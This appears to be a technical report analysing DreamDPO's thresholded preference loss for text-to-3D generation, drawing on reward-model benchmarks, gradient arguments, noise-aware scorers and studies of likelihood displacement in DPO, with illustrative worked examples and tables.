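HPSv3's training data also left out the hardest cases. According to *HPSv3* (2025), between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the newly annotated data, and only pairs with more than 95 per cent confidence in the agreement went into training. The labels are therefore reliable, but few of the training examples are near ties. The documentation for *HPSv3* describes two outputs for each image, a mean and a spread that estimates the model's uncertainty, whereas HPSv2 gives only a score.

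Text scorers have benchmarks that test fine distinctions more directly. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on RM-Bench, which varies an answer's style separately from its correctness. The reward model chose the correct answer 84.6 per cent of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 59.5 per cent when the styles matched, and 29.5 per cent when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Random error alone would not bring accuracy below 50 per cent, so the reward model must be favouring style over correctness in many of the pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate.

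RewardBench 2, another text benchmark, has a subset called Ties. Its prompts have several equally good answers, as when a user asks for any colour of the rainbow. A good scorer should give the correct answers similar scores and put all of them clearly above the wrong ones. The reward model that Xie and colleagues tested scored 11.2 out of 100 on Ties, its worst subset. It was weak generally, scoring between 24 and 50 on the other five subsets, and all the models in their experiments were small, with two or three billion parameters. A scorer that fails in this way can put a wide gap between two samples that people consider equally good, and a method that finds near ties by setting a threshold on the score gap will miss those pairs.

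### Similar pairs get weak training

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) argues from the Bradley-Terry gradient that a reward model should learn most from close pairs. The gradient contains the factor $1 - \sigma(d)$, where $d = r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}}$. People choose the winner, so $d$ can be negative if the model scores the loser higher. Like DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$, this factor is larger for a tie than for a pair that the model confidently ranks correctly.

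Xie and colleagues point out that this factor multiplies a second quantity. A typical reward model computes a vector $h$ for each answer, then takes a weighted sum of its entries to get the score, $r = w^\top h + b$. The size of the gradient for the final weights $w$ is exactly

$$\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\, \big\| h_{\text{win}} - h_{\text{lose}} \big\|.$$

The second factor is the *representation distance*, which measures how differently the network represents the two answers. Under a smoothness assumption, it also limits the gradient for the rest of the network.

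The model may represent a correct program and one with a small bug almost identically, at a distance of 0.2, and score the buggy one higher by 0.5. The first factor is then 0.622, so the gradient for the final weights has size 0.12. For a refusal and a harmful answer at a distance of 4, which the model already ranks correctly with a score gap of 2, the first factor is only 0.119, but the gradient has size 0.48, almost four times that of the misranked programs.

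The score gap is $d = w^\top (h_{\text{win}} - h_{\text{lose}})$, so it can't be larger than the length of $w$ times the distance between the two representations. Two samples that the network represents almost identically must therefore get similar scores, even if people strongly prefer one of them. A small gap can mean that the samples are equally good, or that the network hasn't learned to tell them apart.

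To check the effect, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same score difference and found that gradients within each group grew with representation distance. Among the four categories of the original RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. The researchers then divided each pair's loss by its representation distance, relative to a running average. Across two base models and two datasets, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points on reasoning pairs and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on average over all categories. The revised model's score on Ties also improved, but only to 14.8.

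Whether to strengthen training on similar pairs depends on why they are similar. If two programs are nearly identical but a bug makes one useless, the human label is worth learning from. Halpern and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which a language model writes the same answer in several slightly different ways. Comparing those variants adds little information, and the labels may reflect minor quirks of the annotators. DreamDPO's pairs seem closer to the second case because both estimates start from the same rendering, though one may still gain or lose a detail specified in the prompt.

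Xie and colleagues tested only text models, but HPSv2's score has a similar form. For a fixed prompt, the score gap between two images is the dot product of the prompt's vector with the difference between the image vectors. Similar image vectors therefore limit the gap in the same way, and plausibly weaken the training signal too.

### Scoring a blurry estimate

HPSv2 was trained on finished images, mostly generated images and some photographs. DreamDPO uses it to rank one-step estimates, which can be blurry. Blur can hide the details that would decide the ranking. If the steam and the surface of the coffee are barely visible, the score has to depend on colour, contrast and overall shape. Blurry images are also unlike the training data, so HPSv2's accuracy on finished images may not carry over to them.

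Liu and colleagues built a scorer that takes noisy pictures as input and also receives the noise level. They assume that a comparison becomes less certain as noise increases. Their formula replaces the logistic function with $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution:

$$P(\text{win beats lose}) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}}}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma_t^2 + 0.01)}} \right).$$

In their experiments, the noise level $\sigma_t$ equals the timestep, which runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. Under this formula, a gap of 0.5 makes it nearly certain that the higher-scoring sample is better when the pictures are clean, but the probability falls to 73 per cent at noise level 0.4 and 62 per cent at 0.8. DreamDPO uses the same threshold at every timestep.

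Training on several noise levels made Liu and colleagues' scorer more accurate on unfamiliar data. A version trained only on clean pictures reached 74.4 per cent on HPDv3, the source of its training data, but only 59.2 per cent on the older HPDv2. A version trained on all noise levels, with the same fixed uncertainty, reached 75.1 per cent on HPDv3 and 78.7 per cent on HPDv2. Making the uncertainty depend on noise raised the HPDv2 figure to 82.1 per cent and left the HPDv3 figure almost unchanged. These results show that high accuracy on familiar pictures doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere, but they come from a scorer built from a diffusion model and don't measure how well HPSv2 copes with blur.

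### Stable rankings can still be wrong

Noise may affect rankings less than the discussion above suggests. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs from the HPDv3 test set, added fresh noise to each pair ten times, and recorded which image scored higher each time. Their *variation ratio* is the share of the ten rankings that disagree with the majority, ranging from 0 if the order never changes to 0.5 if the rankings split evenly.

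| Noise level | Average variation ratio | Average score lead of the image people preferred | Typical variation in one image's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 1.41 | 0.47 |

The last column is the square root of the average variance Liu and colleagues report. Individual scores vary much more at high noise levels, but the order rarely changes, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable.

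This conclusion is too broad for near ties, because random pairs include many clear wins, whose order noise can hardly change. Suppose a pair's average score gap is 0.05 at noise level 0.4, and the two scores vary independently, each by the typical amount in the table. If the variation is roughly normal, the order will reverse in about 41 per cent of draws. The average variation ratio across all pairs can still be low. If either order were equally likely in 6 per cent of the pairs and the rest never changed order, it would be about 0.023, which matches what Liu and colleagues found at this noise level.

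A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. At noise level 0.4, the same scorer agrees with human choices on only 75.0 per cent of HPDv3 pairs, yet just 2.3 per cent of its repeated rankings depart from the majority. If the random sample is typical of the test set, taking a majority vote over the ten draws could improve accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. Most of the errors would remain because the scorer makes the same mistake each time. For example, a scorer that always ranked the brighter image higher would have a variation ratio near zero, even if people often disagreed with its rankings.

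## Why does pushing the losing sample away go wrong when scores are close?

An update on a near tie can do harm even when the preference model ranks the pair correctly. Zhou and colleagues report "chaotic gradients" but don't derive them or measure how much the gradients vary. Their evidence is a few two-dimensional toy runs, one of which went wrong when they set the threshold to zero. Two samples can get nearly equal scores whether or not they look alike, and the update goes wrong differently in each case. Zhou and colleagues describe only the case where samples are "overly similar" and therefore score nearly the same.

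### Subtraction removes the shared pull

A small model, which is this report's own and not DreamDPO's, shows where the noise could come from. Take one direction in which the rendering could change, such as darkening the coffee. Let $u$ be the step that ordinary score distillation would take in that direction, which is the noise residual with its sign reversed. DreamDPO adds two draws of noise to one rendering, so the steps for the two samples are

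$$u_{\text{win}} = g + n_{\text{win}}, \qquad u_{\text{lose}} = g + n_{\text{lose}}.$$

Here $g$ is the average step over all possible noise draws. It is the same for both samples because they share a rendering, a timestep and a prompt. The terms $n_{\text{win}}$ and $n_{\text{lose}}$ are the deviations from $g$ caused by the particular draws, and each has standard deviation $\sigma_u$.

DreamDPO's starting gradient moves the rendering by $u_{\text{win}} - u_{\text{lose}}$, which equals $n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}$. The subtraction cancels the useful part, the pull $g$, because both samples share it. Subtraction would also reduce the noise if the samples shared it, but the two draws are independent, so their variances add.

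Only the effect of the ranking remains. Let the preference model's scores vary from draw to draw with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, let $\rho$ be the correlation between a sample's step and its score, and let $\Delta$ be the score gap. If steps and scores are jointly Gaussian, the difference between the two steps has

$$\text{mean } \rho\,\sigma_u\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_v}, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sigma_u\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

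The step's mean is proportional to the score gap, but its standard deviation doesn't depend on the gap. Halving the gap therefore halves the useful part of the step and leaves the noise unchanged.

An update that keeps only the win sample's step has mean $g + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\sigma_u \Delta/\sigma_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u\sqrt{1-\rho^2/2}$. Suppose $\rho = 0.1$, $\sigma_u = 1$ and $g = 0.3$, and the gap is half the standard deviation of the scores, so $\Delta/\sigma_v = 0.5$.

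| Update | Average step | Standard deviation | Updates until the total average step equals the total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull and push | 0.05 | 1.41 | about 790 |
| Pull alone | 0.325 | 1.00 | about 9 |

The last column assumes that the noise is independent across updates and that $g$ stays the same. The total average step then grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the total noise grows only with the square root of that number.

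Most of the advantage of using the pull alone is unrelated to preferences. The shared pull supplies 0.3 of the average step of 0.325. The ranking supplies only 0.025, half of what it contributes when the push is included. The preference signal is also slightly weaker relative to the noise without the push (0.025, against 0.036 with it). Dropping the push on a near tie therefore brings back ordinary score distillation, which moves the rendering towards a picture that fits the prompt but doesn't make the preference any clearer.

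The pull $g$ also cancels for clear wins, which Zhou and colleagues' explanation leaves out. With $\rho = 0.1$, the pull alone has a higher ratio of average step to noise than the pull and push together until the gap exceeds 14 times $\sigma_v$, which practically never happens. With $\rho = 0.5$, the pull and push together have the higher ratio once the gap exceeds about 2.3 times $\sigma_v$, which would happen for roughly one pair in nine. Zhou and colleagues don't report measurements of $\rho$, $g$ or either standard deviation, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

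For a picture, the correlation can easily be 0.1 or lower. The preference model scores the clean estimate, which for a fixed rendering is the rendering plus a multiple of $u$ in every direction. If the estimates vary independently and equally in 100 directions, and the score is a linear function of them, the squared correlations between the score and each direction add up to one, so a typical correlation is 0.1. With 10,000 directions it would be 0.01. Under the same linear approximation, when two different-looking estimates nearly tie, the line from the lose estimate to the win estimate is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the score rises. The rendering still takes a full-sized step, but nearly all of it is sideways to that direction, and the next pair moves it sideways along a different line.

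The cancellation requires the same guidance scale for both samples, as in the starting gradient. DreamDPO's final loss amplifies the response to the prompt only for the win sample, so part of the pull remains. The model also assumes equally large noise for both samples and measures progress by the preference model's scores. Ranking errors would reduce the real benefit further.

### Identical samples and tied scores

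Suppose the two noise draws lead to almost the same clean estimate, a white mug of coffee with the handle on the right. The scores are nearly equal, but so are the pictures. The starting gradient moves the rendering by an amount proportional to the difference between the two estimates, so the step is close to zero. Nothing chaotic happens. The update is merely wasted, since the shared pull has cancelled too. (An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales steps by the recent size of the gradient, could enlarge these small steps if many came in a row.)

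Now suppose one estimate shows a blue mug and the other a red one, and HPSv2 scores them 0.2715 and 0.2710. The gap is again below DreamDPO's threshold of 0.001, but the pictures differ in thousands of pixels. The update pushes the rendering a long way from red towards blue. At the next update, with fresh noise, the red mug may score higher by an equally small amount. Over many updates, the rendering may settle on neither colour.

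The phrase "chaotic gradients" fits samples that differ but have tied scores, even though Zhou and colleagues attribute the chaos to samples that are too similar. A threshold on the score gap catches both cases but can't tell them apart. Measuring the distance between the two estimates would show which case applies.

Pushing the losing sample away can do damage when the two samples are very similar, because a fine-tuned network uses the same weights for every sample. A step that makes one sample less likely usually makes similar samples less likely too.

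### How the push can lower the winner's likelihood

Take a network with only two weights. Let the gradient of the win sample's log-likelihood be $(1, 0)$ and that of the lose sample's be $(1.2, 0.3)$. The pull adds the first vector to the weights and the push subtracts the second, so the step is $(-0.2, -0.3)$. For a small step, a sample's log-likelihood changes by the dot product of its gradient with the step:

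$$\text{win: } 1 \times (-0.2) + 0 \times (-0.3) = -0.2,$$
$$\text{lose: } 1.2 \times (-0.2) + 0.3 \times (-0.3) = -0.33.$$

These are changes per unit of step size. Both samples became less likely, including the one the preference model chose. The loser fell further, so the difference between the two grew by 0.13 and the DPO loss went down.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this effect *gradient entanglement*. Write $a$ for the win sample's gradient and $b$ for the lose sample's. After one DPO step,

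$$\Delta \log \pi(x_{\text{win}}) \approx C\,\big(\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(x_{\text{lose}}) \approx C\,\big(a \cdot b - \|b\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is the step size times the DPO weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The win sample becomes less likely whenever $a \cdot b$ is larger than $\|a\|^2$. Equivalently, the cosine of the angle between the gradients has to exceed the ratio of their lengths, $\|a\|/\|b\|$. In the example the cosine is 0.97 and the ratio is 0.81.

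Similarity alone is not enough, because if both gradients had the same length, the ratio of their lengths would be 1, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. The lose sample's gradient must also be longer, and Yuan and colleagues report that it often was in practice.

If the labels were swapped, the step would be $(0.2, 0.3)$ and both samples would become more likely, by 0.33 for the new winner and 0.2 for the new loser. In a near tie, a small scoring error can therefore determine whether the network becomes more or less likely to produce samples like these two.

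Tied samples that differ from each other don't cause this particular problem. With gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.1, 1.2)$, the win sample rises by 0.9 and the lose sample falls by 1.35, as DPO is designed to do. But the network becomes less likely to produce a sample that may be just as good as the winner.

Yuan and colleagues also give a version of the formula for losses such as SimPO, which can weight the pull and the push differently. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, apply a similar analysis to losses that score the two samples separately instead of through a shared margin. They call the term containing $a \cdot b$ the "coupling drag" on the winner, and report that the two gradients usually point in roughly similar directions during fine-tuning. They also give a range of relative weights that lowers the loser without lowering the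 winner. In the two-weight example, the push would have to be between 0.78 and 0.83 times as strong as the pull, a narrow range when the samples are this similar.

The same arithmetic should apply to Diffusion-DPO, whose gradient also gives both samples' terms the same weight and subtracts one from the other. But the experiments that follow all use models that produce text.

### Likelihood displacement in language models

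In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term *likelihood displacement* for training that reduces the preference loss while making the preferred responses less likely. They fine-tuned three language models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. The largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, averaged over ten prompts for each combination of model and token pair.

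Probabilities add up to one, so other answers must gain what the preferred one loses. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

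Their explanation starts with how a language model chooses a token. The model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and takes its dot product with each token's fixed-length vector. A larger product makes the token more probable. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Every other token gains according to how closely its own vector aligns with that direction.

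In a simplified example, each word has two coordinates, one for how negative it is and one for how naturally it serves as a short answer. "No" is $(1, 1)$, "Never" is $(1.2, 0)$ and "Yes" is $(-1, 1)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-0.2, 1)$, and its dot product is 0.8 with "No" and 1.2 with "Yes". Subtracting "Never" removes the negative meaning it shares with "No", so moving in this direction favours "Yes" over "No", the answer that training was supposed to promote.

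In the experiment closest to a near tie, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal beat a non-refusal. When both or neither were refusals, a learned preference model called PairRM chose the winner. Both responses were refusals for over 70 per cent of prompts.

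Training reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on test prompts were similar. Lowering the probability of one refusal had made refusals in general less likely, and the models complied with requests they had previously refused twice.

Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke the ties at random. The damage therefore came from pushing away one of two similar responses, whichever one that was, and didn't depend on PairRM systematically misjudging which refusal was better. When they trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs that were least similar by a measure the researchers devised, refusal rates no longer fell. They didn't measure PairRM's score gaps, so the experiment shows that comparing two responses of the same kind does harm, but not that small gaps do.

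### Which similar pairs do the damage

Researchers studying likelihood displacement have defined a close pair in several ways, none of them based on the score gap. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO lowered the likelihood of preferred responses on datasets where the two responses had a small *edit distance*, meaning a few insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one into the other.

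Yuan and colleagues worked out what happens to each token when two responses differ by one word in the middle. Nothing changes before the differing word, and at that word the preferred choice becomes more likely. The harm occurs in the words that follow, which are the same in both responses. The pull toward the winning response makes a shared word more likely after the winning opening, while the push away from the losing response makes it less likely after the losing opening. Because the network represents the two openings in nearly the same way, these effects largely work against each other.

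The push on the losing response can outweigh the pull on the winning one. Suppose the network gives the next shared word a probability of 0.9 after the winning opening and 0.8 after the losing one. The gradient on a word's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, is one minus the word's probability, so the pull has strength 0.1 and the push 0.2. If both act on the same raw score, the word becomes less likely in the winning response too. This assumes, as Pal and colleagues did, that the network gives the shared words a higher probability in the winning response. If it gave them a lower probability there, the pull would be stronger.

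To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages, with the correct label as the winner and the opposite label as the loser. The winner's likelihood rose when the answers were just "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when the answers continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", because the push had more shared words to act on.

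The rise for single-word answers seems to contradict Razin and colleagues' results, but the set-ups differ. Yuan and colleagues' proof assumes that the hidden vectors are frozen and only the last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues let the hidden vectors change in their analysis, and in their experiments they trained on one prompt at a time rather than on a whole dataset. Training on a pair of different single-word answers is evidently safe in some set-ups and not in others.

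Edit distance is also a poor guide on more varied data. Razin and colleagues propose the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score instead. Let $H_{\text{win}}$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes along the preferred response, and $H_{\text{lose}}$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_{\text{win}} \cdot H_{\text{lose}} - \|H_{\text{win}}\|^2.$$

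This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, $a \cdot b - \|a\|^2 > 0$, but with hidden vectors in place of gradients. For the vectors in the two-weight example, the left side would be 0.2.

Razin and colleagues selected groups of 512 pairs at five CHES levels from UltraFeedback, a general collection of chat responses, and trained a model on each group separately. The preferred responses' likelihood fell more in groups with higher CHES and rose in the lowest groups. When they grouped the pairs by edit distance instead, the likelihood rose in nearly every group. Pairs with almost identical wording may be too rare in such a dataset for edit distance to matter. CHES also tends to be high when the rejected response is longer, because hidden vectors from different responses nearly always have a positive dot product and a longer response adds more of these products.

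Two papers add other explanations. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, link it to pairs with small likelihood margins, where the reference model assigns both responses about the same probability. These pairs may not be near ties for a preference model, since a reference model can assign the same probability to a good answer and a bad one.

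### A push has no natural stopping point

A sample's probability can't exceed one, so if the winner starts at 0.5, the pull can add at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, to its log-likelihood. The push can lower the loser's log-likelihood without limit. Taking the loser from 0.5 to one in a million lowers it by 13.1, and taking it to one in a trillion lowers it by 26.9. Once the winner is fairly likely, almost any further growth in the margin has to come from the push.

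In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the implicit reward of the preferred responses under standard DPO rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to about −25. Most of the margin of roughly 27 therefore came from pushing down the rejected responses. If zero marks the reference model's likelihood, as in the usual definition, the preferred responses were still more likely than at the start. That would be a milder problem than the one Razin and colleagues found, where the preferred responses ended up less likely than at the start.

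DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, so the push slows down, but nothing restores the probability that the responses have already lost. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, point out that lowering both log-likelihoods by the same amount leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Once the margin is wide, the gradient is close to zero even if both responses have become very improbable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the result as a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero.

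For a near tie, even a modest margin is too wide. The implicit margin that matches people's preference between the two full mugs is only 0.01, but DPO keeps widening the margin past that if the preference model always labels the same mug the winner.

Preference losses for diffusion models replace log-likelihoods with squared errors. The network's error on the win sample can't fall below zero, but its error on the lose sample can grow indefinitely. Some newer losses remove this asymmetry. For example, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that gives each image a finite target for how much better or worse the network should denoise it than the reference model does.

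DreamDPO's starting gradient has no logistic function, so its push doesn't slow down. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two clean estimates stay fixed during a run. If each update pulls the rendering a tenth of the remaining distance toward the win estimate, the pull weakens as the distance shrinks, and after 50 updates only 0.5% of the distance is left. If each update also increases the distance from the lose estimate by a tenth, that push gets stronger as the distance grows, and after 50 updates of pushing alone the rendering is 117 times as far away as it was.

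When the pull toward the win estimate and the push away from the lose estimate act together, the rendering's own position cancels out of the update. Each update moves the rendering by a tenth of the distance between the two estimates, always in the same direction. A rendering that starts at the lose estimate reaches the win estimate after ten updates and then moves past it at the same speed.

In a real run, the diffusion model makes new estimates at every update. If the ranking of near ties is close to random, the steps point in different directions and the rendering wanders. But if the preference model has a consistent bias, the steps add up. For example, a preference model that always ranks the brighter estimate higher would keep brightening the rendering, even after the coffee had washed out to white.

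## How does the DreamDPO piecewise loss work, and does it help?

DreamDPO checks the score gap at every update. If the gap is below a threshold, the scene moves only towards the win sample. Otherwise it also moves away from the lose sample. Zhou and colleagues report good results for the method as a whole, but they changed the guidance scale when they added the threshold, so it is hard to tell what the threshold contributes.

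### One update, step by step

One of the prompts that Zhou and colleagues tested was "a mug filled with steaming coffee". A neural radiance field with parameters $\theta$ represents the mug, and each update changes the field as follows.

1. Pick a random camera position, a random timestep $t$ and two independent draws of Gaussian noise.
2. Render the mug from that camera to get an image $x$.
3. Add each draw of noise to the same image, at the same timestep.
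4. Run the frozen diffusion model on both noisy images and use its predictions to make two one-step clean estimates.
5. Score both estimates with the preference model. The higher score decides the win sample.
6. Subtract the lower score from the higher one to get the score gap, $s_{\text{gap}}$.
7. Compare the gap with the threshold $\tau$, compute the matching gradient and take one step of gradient descent.

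The next update starts again with a new camera position and new noise. The gradient in the last step, which is equation 6 of the preprint, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_t\left[ w(t)\, \epsilon_\phi^{s}(x_t^{\text{win}}; y, t)\, \dfrac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right] & \text{if } s_{\text{gap}} < \tau, \\[2ex] \mathbb{E}_t\left[ w(t)\, \big( \Delta^{\text{win}} - \Delta^{\text{lose}} \big)\, \dfrac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

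where

$$\Delta^{\text{win}} = \epsilon_\phi^{s}(x_t^{\text{win}}; y, t) - \epsilon^{\text{win}}, \qquad \Delta^{\text{lose}} = \epsilon_\phi^{1}(x_t^{\text{lose}}; y, t) - \epsilon^{\text{lose}}.$$

The superscript on $\epsilon_\phi$ is the guidance scale. The win sample gets the full scale $s$, and the lose sample gets a scale of 1, which means no amplification. With HPSv2 as the preference model, $\tau$ is 0.001.

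The preprint's formula for the clean estimates has no guidance scale. If the formula is meant literally, HPSv2 ranks two unguided estimates, and the update moves the mug towards a guided estimate that HPSv2 never scored.

### Below the threshold

Ordinary score distillation multiplies the scene derivative by the noise residual, $\epsilon_\phi^{s} - \epsilon$. The first line of the formula uses the prediction $\epsilon_\phi^{s}$ without subtracting the noise. Subtracting it would make this line ordinary score distillation on the better-scoring of two noise draws.

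The missing term affects the update's stability more than its average direction. The prediction equals the residual plus the added noise, so the printed formula takes the ordinary step and also subtracts a full draw of noise from the rendering. These draws nearly average out over many updates, but they can be large in a single one. If the diffusion model predicted the added noise perfectly, score distillation would leave the mug unchanged, while the printed formula would still add a random pattern to it. Poole and colleagues reduced this variation in DreamFusion by subtracting the added noise from the prediction.

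Taken literally, then, the formula adds noise to the near ties it is supposed to stabilize. That suggests a notation error, although the same expression appears in the pseudo-code. Zhou and colleagues promise in the abstract of their ICML 2025 paper to release the code, which would show which version produced the results. The formula is also the only one in DreamDPO without the noise, so Leng and colleagues may have had it in mind when they cited DreamDPO as a precedent for dropping the noise. The calculations below assume that the noise is subtracted.

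### Above the threshold

The guided prediction is the ordinary prediction plus $(s-1)$ times the *prompt response*, the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Substituting this into the second line of the formula splits it into two parts:

$$\Delta^{\text{win}} - \Delta^{\text{lose}} = (s-1)\big[\epsilon_\phi(x_t^{\text{win}}; y, t) - \epsilon_\phi(x_t^{\text{win}}; \varnothing, t)\big] + \big[\epsilon_\phi^{1}(x_t^{\text{win}}; y, t) - \epsilon^{\text{win}}\big] - \big[\epsilon_\phi^{1}(x_t^{\text{lose}}; y, t) - \epsilon^{\text{lose}}\big].$$

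The first part moves the rendering towards the prompt and depends only on the win sample. The rest is DreamDPO's starting gradient, which is the win residual minus the lose residual, with neither amplified.

How much the push matters therefore depends on the guidance scale. Suppose the unamplified residual in one direction of change is 0.06 for the win sample and 0.04 for the lose sample, and the win sample's prompt response is 0.01.

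| Guidance scale $s$ | Gradient below the threshold | Gradient above the threshold | Share that the push removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 67% |
| 7.5 | 0.125 | 0.085 | 32% |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 4% |

Poole and colleagues found that score distillation works best at a guidance scale of about 100. At that scale, the two gradients are almost the same. The preference model still chooses which noise draw supplies the prompt response, but pushing the lose sample away has little effect. The table's numbers are invented, and in a real update the residuals also fluctuate with the noise, so the push could matter more than the last row suggests.

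The split also offers another reason why the starting gradient failed. Zhou and colleagues blamed near ties, but the starting gradient is also written without a guidance scale for either sample. If both scales are 1, nothing amplifies the prompt. If both are $s$, the two prompt responses mostly cancel because they come from the same rendering. Either way, the scene gets little steady pull towards the prompt, even on clear wins. The piecewise loss fixes this by amplifying only the win sample, which would work without a threshold.

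Leng and colleagues compared DreamDPO with classifier score distillation, a 2023 method whose gradient is the prompt response alone. The two methods produced similar artefacts on the prompt "zoomed out view of Tower Bridge made out of gingerbread and candy". They explain the similarity by treating human preference as a second classifier alongside the prompt. The formula suggests a more direct explanation, which is that DreamDPO's gradient consists mostly of the prompt response above the threshold and at a large guidance scale.

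### The jump at the threshold

As the score gap rises from 0.00099 to 0.00101, the push away from the lose sample goes from zero to full strength, and the gradient jumps by exactly $\Delta^{\text{lose}}$, the unamplified residual of the lose sample. The loss doesn't strengthen the push as the gap grows further, so it treats a gap of 0.02 the same as a gap of 0.00101.

The loss switches off the push more often when HPSv2's scores vary less between noise draws on the same rendering. If the two scores vary independently and normally, each with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, the share of pairs whose score gap falls below the threshold $\tau$ is $\operatorname{erf}\big(\tau / (2\sigma_v)\big)$, where erf is the error function.

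| Standard deviation of scores, $\sigma_v$ | Pairs without a push at $\tau = 0.01$ | Pairs without a push at $\tau = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.002 | over 99.9% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 6% |

In the first row, DreamDPO at its default threshold is mostly score distillation using the better of two noise samples. In the last row, it almost always pushes away from the losing sample as well. Zhou and colleagues don't report $\sigma_v$ or the share of updates in each branch, so the formula could describe either method.

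The share probably also changes with the timestep. At low noise, both clean estimates are nearly identical to the rendering, so their scores are nearly identical too. At high noise, the diffusion model generates more of the picture itself, so the estimates can differ more. A fixed threshold would then switch off the push mainly at low noise, whether or not the preference model is less reliable there.

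The effect of a given threshold depends on the preference model's score scale. Zhou and colleagues also ran DreamDPO with ImageReward but give no separate threshold for it. Average ImageReward scores in their comparison span 1.89, while average scores on the public HPSv2 leaderboard span about 0.043. A gap of 0.001 is therefore about 1/43 of the HPSv2 range but only 1/1,890 of the ImageReward range. The comparison is rough because the two ranges come from different generators, but with ImageReward a threshold of 0.001 would hardly ever switch off the push away from the losing image.

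### Counting "yes" answers

The threshold is easier to interpret when a vision-language model does the ranking. Zhou and colleagues tested a version in which the score is the number of "yes" answers that Qwen-VL gives to questions such as "Is the leaf shouting?" for the prompt "A shouting leaf". The threshold $\tau$ is 1. Scores are whole numbers, so a gap below 1 is always an exact tie. The algorithm must still pick a winner, but the choice hardly matters because the update amounts to ordinary score distillation on one of the two draws.

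With a single question, the push occurs only when one estimate gets a "yes" and the other a "no". If each estimate independently has a 10 per cent chance of showing a shouting leaf, 18 per cent of pairs qualify. If the diffusion model never produces a shouting leaf, no pair qualifies. Both examples assume that Qwen-VL answers correctly. Ranking can only select from what the diffusion model sometimes produces. Zhou and colleagues similarly list the generative model's ability as a limit on what AI feedback can achieve.

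The threshold does not protect against a wrong answer. Suppose neither estimate shows a shouting leaf, but Qwen-VL wrongly answers "yes" 5 per cent of the time. Then 9.5 per cent of pairs get a full push because exactly one of the two answers is wrong. A threshold of 2 would require at least two disagreements, but then prompts with only one question would never produce a push.

In one example for this version, the baseline produced an elephant standing still for the prompt "A dancing elephant". Zhou and colleagues made "elephant stays on the ground" the criterion for the lose sample, and the new elephant lifted a leg. Other examples correct the number of objects or their attributes. In these examples, the questions steered the scene, but there is no success rate over a set of prompts. Zhou and colleagues also warn that calling an outside model makes the method less stable and that the questions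 need careful design.

### Testing the threshold on flat images

The direct evidence for the threshold $\tau$ comes from a test in which Zhou and colleagues ran DreamDPO on 2D images instead of 3D scenes and lowered $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0. Smaller thresholds gave more detailed images until $\tau$ reached zero, where they describe the gradient as chaotic. They recommend a small, nonzero threshold. They show only the resulting images, with no score for detail or measurement of the gradient's variance.

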